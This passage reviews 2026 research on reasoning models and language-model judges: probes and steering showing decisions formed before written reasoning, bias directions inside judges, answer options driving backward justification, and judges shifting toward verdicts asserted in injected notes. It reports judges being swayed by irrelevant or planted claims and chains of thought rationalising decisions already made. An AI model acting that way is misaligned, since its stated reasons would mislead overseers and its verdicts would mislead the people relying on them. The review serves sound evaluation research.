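Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool. In some cases, the probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Prediction alone doesn't prove that the model had already decided. If someone asks for today's weather, an observer can guess that the model will call a tool, even if the model hasn't decided yet.

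The researchers therefore also *steered* the models, changing their internal numbers in the direction associated with the opposite decision. This reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. When a decision was reversed, the chain of thought often justified the new one. This is good evidence that an early leaning can shape the reasons, although choosing a tool is a simpler decision than grading an essay.

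Some decisions form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose between acting and abstaining. It tested how often a probe could tell a case where the model acted from one where it abstained, where chance is .50. The probe scored .64 to .68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, barely better than a prediction from the input text alone (.63). It scored .976 at the end.

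Some of that final jump may occur because the model is about to write its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before a model first wrote its final answer in its conclusion, but reached .857 one token before. A model has to prepare a word before writing it, so a probe that succeeds at that point may have detected the next word rather than the moment of decision. This objection doesn't apply to predictions made before any reasoning, and it can't explain why the *Why2Speak* probe did so badly earlier.

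*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities of the possible verdict words to test whether a judge had seriously considered the verdict "conflicting". For judges that reason first, this check comes too late, because the judge has already settled on a verdict in its written reasoning and the verdict word only repeats it. The reasons seem to contain the decision in such cases, but the probabilities can't show whether the judge reached it while writing them or before.

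### A bias direction inside judges

Two studies examine the internal workings of judges. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without irrelevant additions. One addition, a note that 87 per cent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. Unflattering additions lowered every judge's scores overall, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Flattering ones changed scores much less, and a note that 92 per cent of reviewers had found the answer helpful even lowered Llama's scores.

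In three judges whose internal numbers they could inspect, the researchers compared those numbers for the same answer with and without the addition. The difference tended to lie in a particular direction for each type of bias. Steering replaces *h*, the list of internal numbers at one layer, with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is that direction and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* made a judge score a clean answer as though it carried the unflattering note, and a negative *α* brought the score of an answer with the note back close to normal.

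Changing the numbers by the same amount in a random direction had at most about a tenth of the effect, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. The direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of the right one but several times the effect of a random one, which suggests that the biases partly overlap. Xu and colleagues say that the direction is enough to control the bias, but that the bias may also arise in other ways. They found the direction using cases in which the score had moved by at least two points, so it may describe strong biases better than weak ones.

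The judges in these experiments gave their scores without a chain of thought, so a bias can determine a score without working through written reasons. When judges were asked for a chain of thought, unflattering additions still had more effect than flattering ones. To test whether written reasons can carry the bias, researchers could steer a judge only while it writes its reasons and stop before it writes the score. If the score still shifts, either the reasons or traces left by the steering must have carried the bias. Pasting the same reasons into a fresh, unsteered run would test the reasons without the traces.

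Judges may also contain useful information that their verdicts don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with people only 45.6 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. A probe trained on their internal numbers and human labels agreed 84.6 per cent of the time, or 68.6 per cent after the researchers removed the influence of features such as length. Reasoning might help a judge use this information, but the experiment didn't test that.

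Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish between information a probe can find in a judge, information whose alteration would change the verdict, and information the judge actually used. Their experiments establish the first two, but many arguments that a model "already knew" its answer depend on the third.

### Working backwards from the options

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found something like people's defensive bolstering in language models tested on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In one benchmark, HiToM, characters move objects and sometimes deceive one another, and the model has to identify, for example, where one character thinks another believes an object is.

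The questions normally come with a list of possible answers. Reasoning models often looked for reasons to justify one of the listed options instead of following the story to its conclusion. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1 to 62.9 per cent, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent.

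The harm may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated at that length. In some of them, the model may have run out of room before answering. If so, removing the options could have helped by shortening the search. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose to 70.6 per cent with the options still there, which also fits this explanation.

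As in bolstering, the models searched from a conclusion to its support. The cause was different, because the models had not told anyone their answer and had no position to defend. A list of conclusions was enough to make them search this way. A judge comparing two answers always has such a list, and it may start looking for merits in one of them before working out what a good answer would contain.

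Gong and colleagues hid the answer options until the model had finished reasoning and limited how often it could reconsider. This improved results on HiToM but not on two other benchmarks, whose questions were more open, so a model might reach a sensible answer that wasn't among the options. The equivalent for a judge is to answer the question before seeing the candidate answers. This should work better for mathematics than for poetry, because a judge learns little about whether someone else's poem is good by writing its own.

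### What the audience wants to hear

People also adjust their reasons to an audience whose views they know. A model judge can get someone's views only from its input, or infer them from what it learned in training. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers added a note to the input of judges assessing the work of AI agents. The note attributed a verdict to a named source. The judges' verdicts shifted towards that one, most when the source was an expert in the field and least when it was another model judge. Notes that used "definitely" had more effect than notes that used "might".

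A note that named the source but gave no verdict had about as much effect as unrelated text of the same length. Asking the judge to check for a particular fault had much less effect than asserting that the fault was there. The judges therefore seem to have responded more to the claim itself than to the mention of an important person. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did. Similarly, unflattering notes had more effect than flattering ones in the experiments on bias directions.

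The note had about twice as much influence in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, or in a final user message as it did in the middle of the record, where it appeared as one of the assistant's own messages. Judges may defer to developers and users, but the beginning and end of an input could also be influential for other reasons, and the notes attributed the verdict to an outside source rather than to either of them. A more direct test would keep the opinion and its position the same, and vary only whether it is attributed to the user, the developer or a stranger.

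If language-model judges shifted most towards the user's opinion, they might be treating it as evidence, which is reasonable when the opinion comes from an expert. They might also have learned to agree with users because training rewarded answers that people liked. The shift therefore would not show that the judges care about their reputation, as people who expect to meet their audience may.

Researchers could separate the use of evidence from adaptation to a reader by putting an expert's opinion in the prompt and varying whether that expert will read the judge's reasons. A judge that only weighs evidence should shift toward the opinion equally in both conditions. A larger shift when the expert will read the reasons would show adaptation to an audience, though it could still be a learned habit. Either way, the remedy differs from the one for people, because anonymity can free people from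 an audience's disapproval, but a judge will keep using an opinion that remains in its prompt.

A judge can also be told that someone will review its reasons, without being told the reviewer's views. In people, this warning led to more complex thinking, which improved some judgments but weakened others by giving irrelevant facts more weight. A model might adopt a more careful writing style without checking anything more carefully. A test should therefore measure accuracy on answers with known labels, and compare the warning with a neutral sentence of the same length. Adding irrelevant facts to some of the answers would show whether the warning also makes the judge give those facts more weight.

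The timing of the warning would be worth varying too. Accountability helped the jurors in the Mr Grey case only when they learned of it before reading the evidence. A language model processes its input in order, so a warning after the answers can't change how the model first processed them. But unlike a juror working from memory, the model can still refer to every word of the answers while it writes its reasons, so getting the warning late might matter less.
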